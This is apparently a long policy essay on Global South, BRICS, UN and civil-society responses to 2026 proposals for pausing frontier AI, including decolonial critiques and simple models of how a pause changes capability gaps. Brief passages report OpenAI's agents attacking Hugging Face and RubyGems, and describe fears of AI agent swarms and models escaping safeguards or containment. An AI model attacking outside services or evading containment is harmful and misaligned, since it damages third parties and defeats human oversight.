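Buterin's switch would shut down large AI chips worldwide, but most countries own hardly any. Governments of poorer countries have generally been more afraid of going without AI than of AI itself. They had three major opportunities to express this developmentalist view in 2026: an AI summit in New Delhi in February, a BRICS meeting there in September, and the annual debate at the United Nations later that month.

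### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The February meeting was the fourth in a series of international AI summits. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". South Korea hosted the second in 2024 and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and was the first developing country to host a summit in the series.

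India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the summit's declaration, which has seven pillars, or "chakras". Each comes with at least one voluntary product:

| Pillar | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on access to the basic resources for building AI |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful uses for other regions to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | Shared tools, benchmarks and good practices, with a guidance note |
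| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles and a playbook on energy-efficient, resilient AI |

The endorsing states mostly "take note of" these products, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without promising to follow it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) observed that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. NDTV's *85 countries rally behind New Delhi Declaration* explained the voluntary wording as a way to bridge the priorities of advanced AI economies and those of developing countries that want access to the technology.

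Only the pillar on trust deals with danger. The states called secure and robust AI the foundation for trust and for "maximizing societal and economic benefits". They recognised the importance of voluntary measures led by industry and of better understanding AI's "potential security aspects". They did not mention extinction, loss of control, catastrophic harm or a pause.

News reports disagree about how many states endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. NDTV counted 85 countries and Daily Sabah 86, plus two international organisations. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations combined, while Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU. The ministry's official list has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and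 the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries. Late signatures probably explain most of the difference.

That is three times as many countries as endorsed the Bletchley warning, partly because the Delhi text requires so little of anyone. The list also complicates the idea that poorer countries pushed safety off the agenda. It includes all 27 EU members, the United States, Britain and China, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. A country's absence doesn't prove that it disagreed, since a small government may not have sent anyone. Still, the American government had already shown in Paris how little it wanted to discuss safety, so leaving out catastrophic risk suited Washington at least as well as it suited poorer countries.

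### The BRICS declaration

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its leaders adopted a joint declaration in New Delhi on 12 September, the day Amodei published his call for a slowdown. They recognised that AI presents "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, according to 朱's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. 人民网's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026), a summary on the website of China's *People's Daily*, adds that the leaders considered AI vital to a fair and prosperous future, especially for the Global South.

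The BRICS leaders proposed no restraint on frontier AI development. MK (2026) criticises them for this in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper *The Pioneer*. MK complains that the leaders recognised AI's risks but treated safety as just one goal alongside access, innovation and growth. MK writes that they discussed how societies could adopt AI while the companies building it were warning that development had become reckless.

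The complaint is a little unfair about the timing, because diplomats negotiate such texts well in advance and could hardly have responded to an essay published the same day. But in July, two months before the summit, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the leaders had some evidence of danger that the states at the February summit lacked.

President Xi Jinping of China proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS countries that would share models and code for members to adapt. The Hindi newspaper article *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (Jagran, 2026) describes this as a way to give developing countries access to AI and as a reply to President Trump's restrictions. A country that downloads an open model can keep using it even if the supplier later withdraws it, but would still depend on Chinese developers for the next version.

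The BRICS leaders also wanted more influence. In the *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (El Ciudadano, 2026), they committed to "greater and more meaningful participation" by developing countries in global decisions. But BRICS members don't all have the same interests in AI. The group's science academies warned in their *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (Indian National Science Academy, 2026) that AI capability was concentrated in a few countries and firms. China is one of those countries and would be included in any serious negotiation about a slowdown, whereas Ethiopia, another BRICS member, might not be.

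At the end of October, members of BRICS parliaments met in New Delhi and again supported fair access to AI for the Global South, as IANS reported in *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

### Speeches at the United Nations

World leaders gathered in New York ten days after the BRICS summit, when the proposed slowdown was already widely known. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements by governments other than those of China and the Western AI powers.

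Nigeria gave the most defiant statement. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering it for President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but said it could also transform healthcare, education, farming and government. Nigeria had been one of the 28 countries at Bletchley that warned of catastrophic harm from AI. Calling that fear paranoia doesn't answer it, and the evidence for it had grown since Bletchley.

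Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka of the Democratic Republic of Congo said that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide", and Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh, used nearly the same words in saying he did not want it to become an AI divide. Rahman asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Suminwa supported a UN fund to help countries build their own abilities, and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, most of which comes from her country.

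Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that his country took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI. But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning that a few countries or companies could use a slowdown to control who gets the technology. Dar's position is the most useful of the four for a negotiator, because it sets a condition that a slowdown could meet.

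Of these four countries, only Bangladesh is on the official list from the February summit. The declaration's promises of access evidently hadn't settled the matter, even for the governments that most want access.

### Exclusion as a danger

The case for access starts with what poorer countries could lose. Nearly five million children die each year before the age of five, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. An AI that helped a village nurse recognise pneumonia, or a farmer save a crop, could do a great deal of good there. Libertarians argue that delaying AI would cause deaths, and developmentalists add that many of the dead would be people who had no part in the race that made AI dangerous.

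Countries that start late can catch up, so a late start is not an existential risk in the usual sense. A permanent divide would be much closer to one, because if a few countries owned all the capable AI and everyone else lost the means to earn a living or influence events, most of humanity would permanently lose its prospects.

As an argument against a pause, this has a gap. Most of those children die of illnesses that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. They lack clinics, staff and medicine, and about 600 million people in Africa lack electricity. A cheap model that already exists, in a language the nurse speaks and on a phone she can charge, would help more than a better model in California. Neither the 2023 letter nor Amodei's plan would withdraw existing models. (Sanders's September bill might.)

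However, today's best models lead to next year's cheap ones. The best models that anyone can download are only some months behind the frontier, so a long pause would eventually limit what a rural clinic could afford. The harm to such a clinic would be small if the pause lasted six months but could be large if it lasted ten years.

Rapid AI progress could hurt poorer countries too. India and the Philippines earn a lot from programming, office work and customer service for companies abroad. If AI takes over this work, countries such as Bangladesh and Kenya may lose a route out of poverty before they have had much chance to use it. Someone who cares mainly about development could therefore support the rapid spread of current models while wanting slower progress on new ones.

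### Who writes the rules

Countries that lead in a technology usually write its rules, and they tend to write rules they already meet. Under Amodei's plan, today's frontier companies would agree on the first standards. A company in Lagos that reached the frontier ten years later would have to meet standards its competitors had helped write. If the people who decide when work may resume also profit from keeping others out, it is fair to call this "gatekeeping". Some civil-society groups call it neocolonialism.

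Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados told the UN that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African stake in the rules. But more than 190 governments would need years to agree on anything detailed, while Amodei fears a seriously destructive swarm of AI agents within six to twelve months.

Some of this conflict goes away if a small group agrees on a short pause and a larger one decides what follows. Finland and Norway proposed something in between on 21 September, when they called for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a possible international institution. The Norwegian government said 22 leaders supported the call. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member, next meets in May 2027.

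### Carbon and nuclear precedents

Poorer countries have often objected when countries that benefited first asked others to wait. Rich countries burned coal and oil for more than a century before anyone proposed limits. The 1992 UN climate convention therefore includes the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that every country must act but that those with more money and more responsibility for the problem must do more. According to 人民网, the BRICS leaders reaffirmed this principle in September and opposed carbon border charges, which make importers pay for the emissions from producing foreign goods. They applied the principle to climate and energy but not to AI.

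The comparison with climate policy would support a frontier pause better than one might expect. A limit on frontier training would rule out something poor countries weren't doing, and the leading companies would bear the first cost, whereas a poor country that gives up coal loses electricity it could have had this year. The export ban in Sanders's March bill is more like the carbon border charges, because the poorest countries would find it hardest to afford the laws the ban requires.

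The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gives latecomers more reason for distrust. It recognised five countries as nuclear powers and required every other member to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament, and all members gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. More than half a century later, all five still have their weapons. India and Pakistan never joined, and India has long called the treaty discriminatory. Both governments have reason to ask how long a temporary arrangement will last and who can end it.

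### Does a pause freeze the hierarchy?

MK warns that a pause without wider access would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". A simple calculation shows how much that depends on who pauses.

Suppose a follower is nine months behind a leader and both improve at the same speed. If only the leader pauses for six months, the gap shrinks to three months, whereas if both pause, it stays at nine.

Suppose that only the leader halts, but chip controls cut the follower's speed by half. The follower makes three months of progress during the halt, which leaves a gap of six months. When the leader starts again at full speed, the follower falls behind by half a month every month. After half a year the gap is back to nine months, and it keeps widening by six months a year.

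| Arrangement | Gap after 6 months, when any halt ends | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt, no chip controls | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Leader halts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both halt | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Leader halts, controls halve the follower's speed | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| No halt, controls halve the follower's speed | 12 | 15 | 21 |

All gaps are in months, and each starts at 9.

With the same chip controls but no halt, after a year the follower would be 15 months behind instead of nine. The halt therefore narrows the gap that the controls widen, but Amodei's plan includes both, so a follower would experience them as one policy.

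Suppose the original gap is *G* months, the leader halts for *H* months, and the follower moves at a fraction *s* of the leader's normal speed. If the follower doesn't catch up, the halt shrinks the gap to *G* − *sH*. The gap then grows by 1 − *s* months every month and returns to *G* after *sH*/(1 − *s*) months. After a six-month halt, that takes six months if controls slow the follower to half speed, but four and a half years if they slow it by only a tenth. Weak controls would therefore let most of the benefit of a halt last for years.

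Real companies would not behave this neatly. During a halt, a leader could buy chips and work out better algorithms on paper, then jump ahead when the halt ended. If it saved up four months of progress, the gap in the second row would be seven months instead of three. Followers also learn from leaders by studying their published methods and training on their models' outputs, so they would probably slow down as they ran out of things to copy, even without chip controls.

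"Both halt" could also mean either that everyone stops training or that nobody may go above a certain level. The 2023 letter asked for the second, with a ceiling at GPT-4. A follower below a ceiling can keep improving until it reaches it. Over six months, a worldwide ceiling at the leader's level would produce the same result as the second row, and over nine months the follower would catch up. The claim that a pause freezes the hierarchy is therefore true only if everyone stops training or something else holds the follower back.

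For this reason, a ceiling appeals to a follower and may worry a leader such as Amodei, who would slow down only as far as the democracies' lead allows. If only the leader stops, the follower can overtake it and build the dangerous systems the halt was meant to prevent. A ceiling that binds everyone avoids this if inspectors can verify compliance in both countries.

Few developing countries are followers in this sense. Nobody in Nigeria, for example, trains models like Anthropic's. A Nigerian company wants to know which models it can buy or download, at what price, and whether the supplier can cut it off. If the leaders halt and the makers of open models carry on, the company soon gets a free model that is closer to the best available. If the makers of open models have to halt too, the company has to wait for a better one. Governments that want access should therefore care less about whether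 there is a pause than about where its ceiling is and whether open models below it can keep improving.

### Restraint with access

Some writers in the Global South think their governments have been too quick to leave catastrophic risk to others. Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan researcher, and co-authors made this case in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024). Highly capable AI could harm countries that don't build it, and human extinction would include them too. If AI helped someone start a pandemic, places with few hospital beds and no vaccine factories would probably suffer most. A botnet of the kind Amodei fears would attack badly protected computers first, and poorer governments have less money to protect theirs.

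This changes the fairness argument, because people in Bangladesh share the danger but few of the profits. They have at least as much reason as people in California to want the builders to be careful. The strongest reply is that governments have limited staff and money, and a health ministry facing cholera this year can't spend much on a danger that may arrive in five years. But supporting limits on foreign companies costs a government very little compared with building an AI industry, so the two aims compete less than they seem to.

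MK makes a developmentalist argument for a pause that does not rely on the risk of extinction, so someone who finds talk of extinction far-fetched can accept it. MK writes that no government should base policy on one researcher's worst-case forecast, but that governments should not wait for the worst case when failures keep happening. In one such failure, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes free software to programmers, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

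The pause would be temporary and verifiable. Frontier companies would admit independent evaluators, as Amodei also proposes. Governments would agree on capability levels that trigger more testing or a temporary halt, so they wouldn't have to decide whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence. India would open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on an agreement with outside inspectors and a fixed date for review. In exchange for restraint, MK wants wider access, computing power for public purposes and AI systems in local languages. MK admits that India has not yet shown such leadership. At the UN later that month, India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

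A fixed review date answers part of Pakistan's worry, because a pause that expires can't protect the leaders for long. The two halves of MK's plan conflict for models near the dangerous level, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Open access is therefore reasonable only for models well below that level. Companies could offer the more capable ones as an online service, which they can monitor and shut off, but then a few companies would again decide who gets the technology. Dar's condition would be hard to meet for the most powerful models unless someone other than their owners, such as an international body, decided who could use them.

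Poorer countries also have bargaining power. Suminwa and Lamola both pointed to minerals, but cobalt goes mostly into batteries and gives much less control over AI than advanced chips do. These countries' cooperation may be worth more, because a single country could undermine a worldwide limit, as Milei's invitation to AI companies showed. Every government that could host a large data centre can therefore ask for something in return for agreeing not to shelter unlicensed development. The leading countries would lose far less by granting cheap access to existing models and a vote on when a pause ends than they could lose from an unmonitored data centre.

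## Global South civil society and the decolonial critique

Governments don't speak for everyone in the Global South. Campaign groups there have complained for years that the AI industry takes labour, minerals and data from poorer countries and gives them little say in what it builds. In July 2026, two coalitions of these groups raised this complaint at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Their argument draws on decolonial theory, which holds that colonial power relations outlived the empires. The theory leads some people to dismiss talk of extinction, but it can also support a moratorium.

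### The July statement

The Global Digital Justice Forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 civil-society organisations from the Global South, and the Global South Alliance links 26 organisations in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). APC published their text as *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) on 3 July, three days before the Dialogue opened. CIPESA (2026), an African internet-policy organisation and Alliance member, also published it.

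The coalitions say that AI "has consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". Neocolonialism is outside control of an independent country through trade, debt or technology rather than soldiers and governors. They blame a handful of American and Chinese companies. Communities in the South supply these companies with cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water, but have no power over what the companies make. President Xi's offer of shared open models would probably not satisfy the coalitions, because they complain that even open models often run on infrastructure that a few corporations own.

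They put these companies' share of the world's AI data-centre capacity at over 90%, without citing a source. The figure probably comes from University of Oxford research, reported by the *New York Times* in 2025, which found that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. This doesn't establish who holds total capacity, though few people doubt that the two countries dominate. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an estimate by the think tank RAND of model use rather than computer ownership: American models received about 93% of visits to the main language-model websites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%.

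The coalitions made five demands:

| Demand | What the coalitions want |
|---|---|
| End "AI extractivism" | Developers follow the precautionary principle and answer to democratic control, with a global minimum standard for work, knowledge and the environment |
| Common but differentiated responsibilities | Global commitments to pay for AI infrastructure and models that people in the South lead |
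| End corporate impunity | A moratorium on selling or using systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations |
| Fair data governance | "Development sovereignty" over data that crosses borders, with privacy rights for communities as well as individuals |
| Public computing power | A "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, that researchers in developing countries can use |

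The second demand applies to AI the principle that BRICS leaders reaffirmed two months later only for climate and energy.

The coalitions do not mention extinction. Their moratorium covers uses such as remote face recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons, not frontier development, so a company could go on training models of any size.

The precautionary principle would take them further than this. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing damage that could be serious or irreversible. Extinction is irreversible, so anyone who applies the principle to AI and thinks extinction is a real possibility has a reason to support a pause, even if nobody can estimate the risk precisely.

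By the end of July both coalitions had taken a small step in that direction. With three others, they set out their conclusions from Geneva in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They wanted a precautionary approach to be the baseline for all AI development, and listed systems that governments should prohibit or suspend, including AI that meaningfully enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. An engineered pandemic is one way AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe, although the coalitions present the ban as a matter of human rights.

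### Coloniality

Decolonial theorists distinguish colonialism, the rule of one people over another's territory, from coloniality, the patterns of power that remain after the rulers leave. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) applied this idea to machine learning in *Decolonial AI*. They describe technology companies as metropoles, or imperial centres, with consumers and civil society on the periphery. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, so the critique has come partly from within the industry.

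Mohamed and colleagues criticise the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017. The principles concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence. Mohamed and colleagues call both critical issues, so they are not arguing that these concerns are a distraction. They object that the drafters neither recognised that people in the conflict zones of developing countries face such dangers first nor asked whose values the principles represented.

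One example decolonial critics use is an algorithm that American hospitals relied on to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find those with the greatest medical need, but it measured need by how much each patient's treatment had cost. The health system spends less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, so the algorithm rejected them more often. People who worry about misaligned AI will recognise this kind of failure. Decolonial critics also ask who chose cost as the measure, and why nobody who would suffer from that choice was in a position to object.

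Mohamed and colleagues admit that dividing the world into metropole and periphery can oversimplify it, and that scholars risk speaking for the oppressed. For example, India is on the periphery of the American AI industry, but the Indian government has plenty of power over a village where someone wants to build a data centre.

### Data workers and water

The journalist Karen Hao provides much of the evidence for the theory in *Empire of AI* (2025). She describes Kenyans whom an OpenAI contractor paid roughly $1.50 to $3.75 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Some suffered lasting psychological harm.

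The labelling was safety work, because OpenAI needed it to train a filter that would keep such material away from users. It made the product safer for customers around the world, but the burden fell on a few people in Nairobi. Advocates of a pause want companies to use the time for safety research, some of which could require more labour of this kind. A decolonial critic can therefore ask who would do the safety work during a pause, and on what terms.

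Hao's evidence on water is less reliable. She reported on residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, who fought a data centre that Google planned to cool with local water. In the first edition of her book, she wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's population. An error in units had made this figure about a thousand times too high, and Hao corrected it after the blogger Andy Masley questioned it. A data centre that may use about as much water as the whole district is still a serious matter in a drought. In 2024 Google said it would redesign the project to use air cooling.

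### Who is "humanity"?

Decolonial critics object that statements about existential risk usually name humanity as the victim, as if humanity were a single subject and everyone were equally exposed to danger. Singh and Vale make this case in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. They borrow an idea from disaster research, that harm depends on a hazard, how exposed people are to it, and how vulnerable they are. The same earthquake, for example, kills more people where the houses are weak. Singh and Vale argue that people who study AI risk concentrate on one hazard, superintelligence, and neglect exposure and vulnerability.

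Singh and Vale describe three dangers to people in the Global South. Northern armies use autonomous or partly autonomous weapons there. Automation may end the call-centre and factory work that rich countries outsource. The AI industry's mines and electronic waste damage places whose governments can't afford to enforce environmental rules. Singh and Vale consider these risks as large and as morally important as those that existential-risk writers predict.

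Singh and Vale's examples do not support so strong a claim. Human operators directed many of the drone strikes that they count as harm from autonomous weapons. A UN panel did report that autonomous drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya, but a Turkish company made the model the panel named, which complicates the picture of Northern weapons and Southern victims. Singh and Vale also cited a forecast that chatbots' share of customer-service work could rise from below 10% before the Covid pandemic to 35% by the end of 2021, but the Philippine outsourcing industry kept adding jobs until at least 2024. They could still be proved right if AI becomes more capable, but losing an industry, however terrible for the people in it, is not the same as everyone dying.

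Singh and Vale are more persuasive about what existential-risk writers count as a loss. Bostrom's existential catastrophes include a "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismal and can't be repaired. He defines technological maturity as coming close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. Singh and Vale object that this makes endless accumulation the purpose of history. They suggest that a future with obedient superintelligence, ecological collapse and widespread misery in poor countries should count as flawed too. It would under Bostrom's definition, provided the misery were permanent. A person can also fear extinction without accepting his idea of progress, just as the risk doesn't depend on the ideologies that Gebru and Torres criticise.

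### Worlds that have already ended

Existential risk usually refers to a future catastrophe, but some peoples have already lived through one. The philosopher Kyle Whyte, a member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, argues in *Indigenous Science (Fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018) that some Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. In 1838, for example, an armed militia marched more than 800 Potawatomi from Indiana to Kansas, and about 40 of them died on the way. Whyte, who writes about climate change rather than AI, objects to stories in which the end of the world is always about to happen, because they let the descendants of settlers imagine themselves as its first victims.

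The usual definition of an existential catastrophe excludes the mass deaths in the Americas after Europeans arrived, because humanity as a whole recovered. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million people had died there by 1600, most of them from diseases that Europeans brought. That was around 90% of the people in the Americas and a tenth of the people in the world, and whole peoples disappeared along with their languages.

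People who study existential risk can reply that the Potawatomi survived, rebuilt their institutions and can still demand justice, and that nobody could do so after human extinction, which is why they define the term this way. The difference is real, but it doesn't apply to the peoples who did not survive, for whom the loss was as complete as extinction.

This history can also make the danger from AI more believable, because it shows what can happen to people when a more powerful group wants their land and doesn't much care whether they live. The fourth step of the usual argument, that nobody could undo a loss of control, is speculative for machines but familiar to many Indigenous peoples. Decolonial critics would add that people did this to other people. These critics expect the owners of AI to do it again long before any machine acts for itself, though someone could reasonably worry about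 both the owners and the machines.

### Who may declare an emergency

Many decolonial critics also hold that those who define a risk gain the right to govern it. Whyte develops a version of this view in *Against Crisis Epistemology* (2021). He argues that people who believe a crisis is new and urgent become willing to treat harm to others as a regrettable necessity, and that colonial governments have often justified themselves this way.

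The Kinzua Dam in Pennsylvania is a good example. The US government completed it in 1965, largely to protect Pittsburgh from floods. It flooded about 10,000 acres of Seneca land, in breach of a 1794 treaty. Pittsburgh's floods were a real danger and the dam reduced them, but the Seneca lost their homes to a plan they had opposed.

Amodei's plan has some of the same features. A country without a frontier company would have no obvious role in setting the first standards, although its people could die if those standards were too weak.

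That is a fair objection to the procedure, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. People who deny the risk are also deciding for everyone else, because development then continues on the companies' terms. Whyte's remedy, to establish relations of consent and trust before people act together, is hard to apply here because these can take generations to build, and Amodei fears serious damage within a year.

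A partial solution is for more countries to help define the risk from the start. In November 2026, Barbados and the UN co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on governments there to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, according to El Punto Crítico's *Urge António Guterres marco global para regular inteligencia artificial* (2026). He said AI was causing the greatest transfer of power in human history. He wanted common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply the rules. Having a small Caribbean state as co-host makes it harder to call AI safety a preoccupation of rich countries.

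### A fair share or different terms

Developmentalists and decolonial critics both complain that a few companies control AI, but they often want different things. A developmentalist wants poorer countries to get a fair share of the technology. A decolonial critic asks whether it should exist in its present form, and who agreed to the terms on which companies build it. In Cerrillos, a developmentalist might ask Google for jobs and cheap computing in return for the water, while the residents wanted the right to refuse.

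The July statement makes both kinds of argument. Its demands for public computing power and money for Southern models are developmentalist, since they would produce more AI, while its demand to end extractivism could produce less. The statement doesn't settle which should take priority if they conflict, for example if a publicly owned data centre in Kenya needs cobalt from a badly run mine.

Decolonial critics need not reject AI altogether. Hao ends her book with Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built speech recognition for the Māori language. In ten days, some 2,500 volunteers recorded more than 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku kept control of the recordings rather than give them to large technology companies, which it feared would sell the language back to its speakers. Developmentalists usually welcome open data and open models because anyone can use them, but Te Hiku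 believes that openness without consent can be another way of taking something.

Projects like this affect the argument about a pause because they don't need a frontier model. Someone who wants small systems under local control would lose little from a halt to the largest models, while a government that hopes to run its hospitals on next year's best model would lose more.

### The September call for a moratorium

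In September, human-rights organisations also began to use the language of existential risk. On the 14th, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote that the AI race was a step towards "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", as Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports. His use of the term covers more than extinction. He also called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" to address existing harms or models that escape human safeguards.

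On 29 September, a group of organisations and experts called for an immediate worldwide halt to frontier AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* puts their number at more than 60, and Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) contains the text. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, was one of the signatories. Earlier that month at the UN, Nigeria's government had refused to surrender the country's technological future to "paranoia". The other signatories included members of IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups, and other organisations and individuals from around the world, so support for the call was not limited to the Global South.

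The signatories are concerned about both present and future harms. They write that the harms "are already here", listing fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, lost entry-level jobs and concentrated wealth, and they also cite experts' warnings of an existential threat. As a further reason, they cite AI developers' own acceptance of the need to slow down, which they call "a significant admission". In 2023, many critics of AI's present harms had treated such statements as marketing.

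They asked governments to impose the moratorium and to start negotiating a binding international agreement. Companies would stop developing, deploying and selling frontier models, and investors would pause their financing and disclose what they had already put in. The halt would last until five conditions were met:

- Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, against international standards for safety and human rights. Certification requires working containment and shutdown mechanisms.
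- Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, as well as their serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies prevent and repair harm to people and the environment throughout their supply chains, and executives can face criminal charges.
- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun containment.
- Strict controls apply in critical sectors such as health and finance.

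The third condition would cover the Kenyan data workers and the mines, so the halt could continue even after someone proved a model was safe. Sanders's data-centre bill works the same way. Under this call, unlike the 2023 letter, existing models would also be withdrawn if they met the definition of frontier AI, which is any advanced or autonomous model with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm. A clinic that relied on such a model would lose it. The definition is vague, since almost any capable model could do severe harm in some circumstances.

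Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* (2025) records that the group had endorsed a more limited proposal the year before. The proposal asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In November 2026 Guterres was still asking them to begin talks, which helps explain why some groups had moved on to demanding a halt.

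Other Southern groups asked for less. On 2 October, a project that an Indian university centre leads with the Global Network Initiative published APC's *MAP-AI Open Letter* (2026). Its 84 signatories, mainly from outside the West, called for "inclusive, coordinated, and rights-centered efforts" on transparency, oversight and accountability. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares the letter with three others, including the July statement by AI company employees. Pielemeier, who directs the Global Network Initiative, found that all four responded to the speed of AI development and called for independent oversight. Few people had signed more than one, which suggests that the groups have limited contact with each other.

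### Unequal danger and caution

Human extinction would also end every community that decolonial critics defend. About seven of the world's eight billion people live in developing countries, so most of the dead would be there. Singh and Vale, writing before the capable models of the past few years, call AI apocalypse "far-off" and a distraction from real hazards. That description is much harder to defend now that people who build AI talk about the end of this decade. Unequal exposure matters a great deal in a pandemic or an economic collapse, but much less in an extinction, because everyone would die.

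Inequality can also be a reason for more caution, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a group gains *B* if AI goes well and loses *L* in a catastrophe that has probability *p*. The gamble is worthwhile for that group only if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, which means *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the owners of AI stand to gain a hundredth of what they could lose, they should accept a risk of up to about 1%. A community that could lose as much but gain only a tenth as much should accept no more than about 0.1%. If that community is also twice as likely to be destroyed, for example because it has few hospitals and the catastrophe is a pandemic, it should object once the owners' own risk passes 0.05%. On these assumptions, the community should want a limit twenty times stricter than the one the owners would choose.

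A developmentalist would dispute the assumption about gains, because a village without a doctor might gain more from AI than a rich suburb would. If so, the village should accept a higher risk than the suburb. The two sides therefore disagree partly about where the benefits will go. Developmentalists expect them to reach the village if governments bargain well, while decolonial critics expect them to go abroad, as the profits from rubber, copper and cobalt did.

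Evidence could narrow this disagreement. If cheap models measurably improve health or incomes in poor countries over the next few years, the case for accepting some risk will be stronger. If those countries mostly supply labour and minerals while their call centres close, their people will have more reason to support a halt, whether or not they think a machine could escape control.

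## Washington and Beijing on a slowdown that might favour the other

American and Chinese companies build almost all of the most capable AI models, so their governments have the most power to bring about or prevent a slowdown. Both governments objected to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 within two days. President Trump said that limiting AI would help China, while Chinese state media said that Amodei's real aim was to hold China back. Both appealed to national sovereignty, arguing that a country should accept no limit that favours its rival.

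### Trump's refusal

Trump first responded on Sunday 13 September, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were bringing up dangers that would never happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

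Trump was blunter on Monday. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes social media posts in which he called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a hoax. He also complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He apparently meant to insult their business sense, but his remark conflicts with the accusation of regulatory capture that his former adviser David Sacks had made the day before. That accusation implies that the leaders want the rules out of greed, because the rules would protect their companies from competition, and they would have no such motive if the rules would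 ruin the companies.

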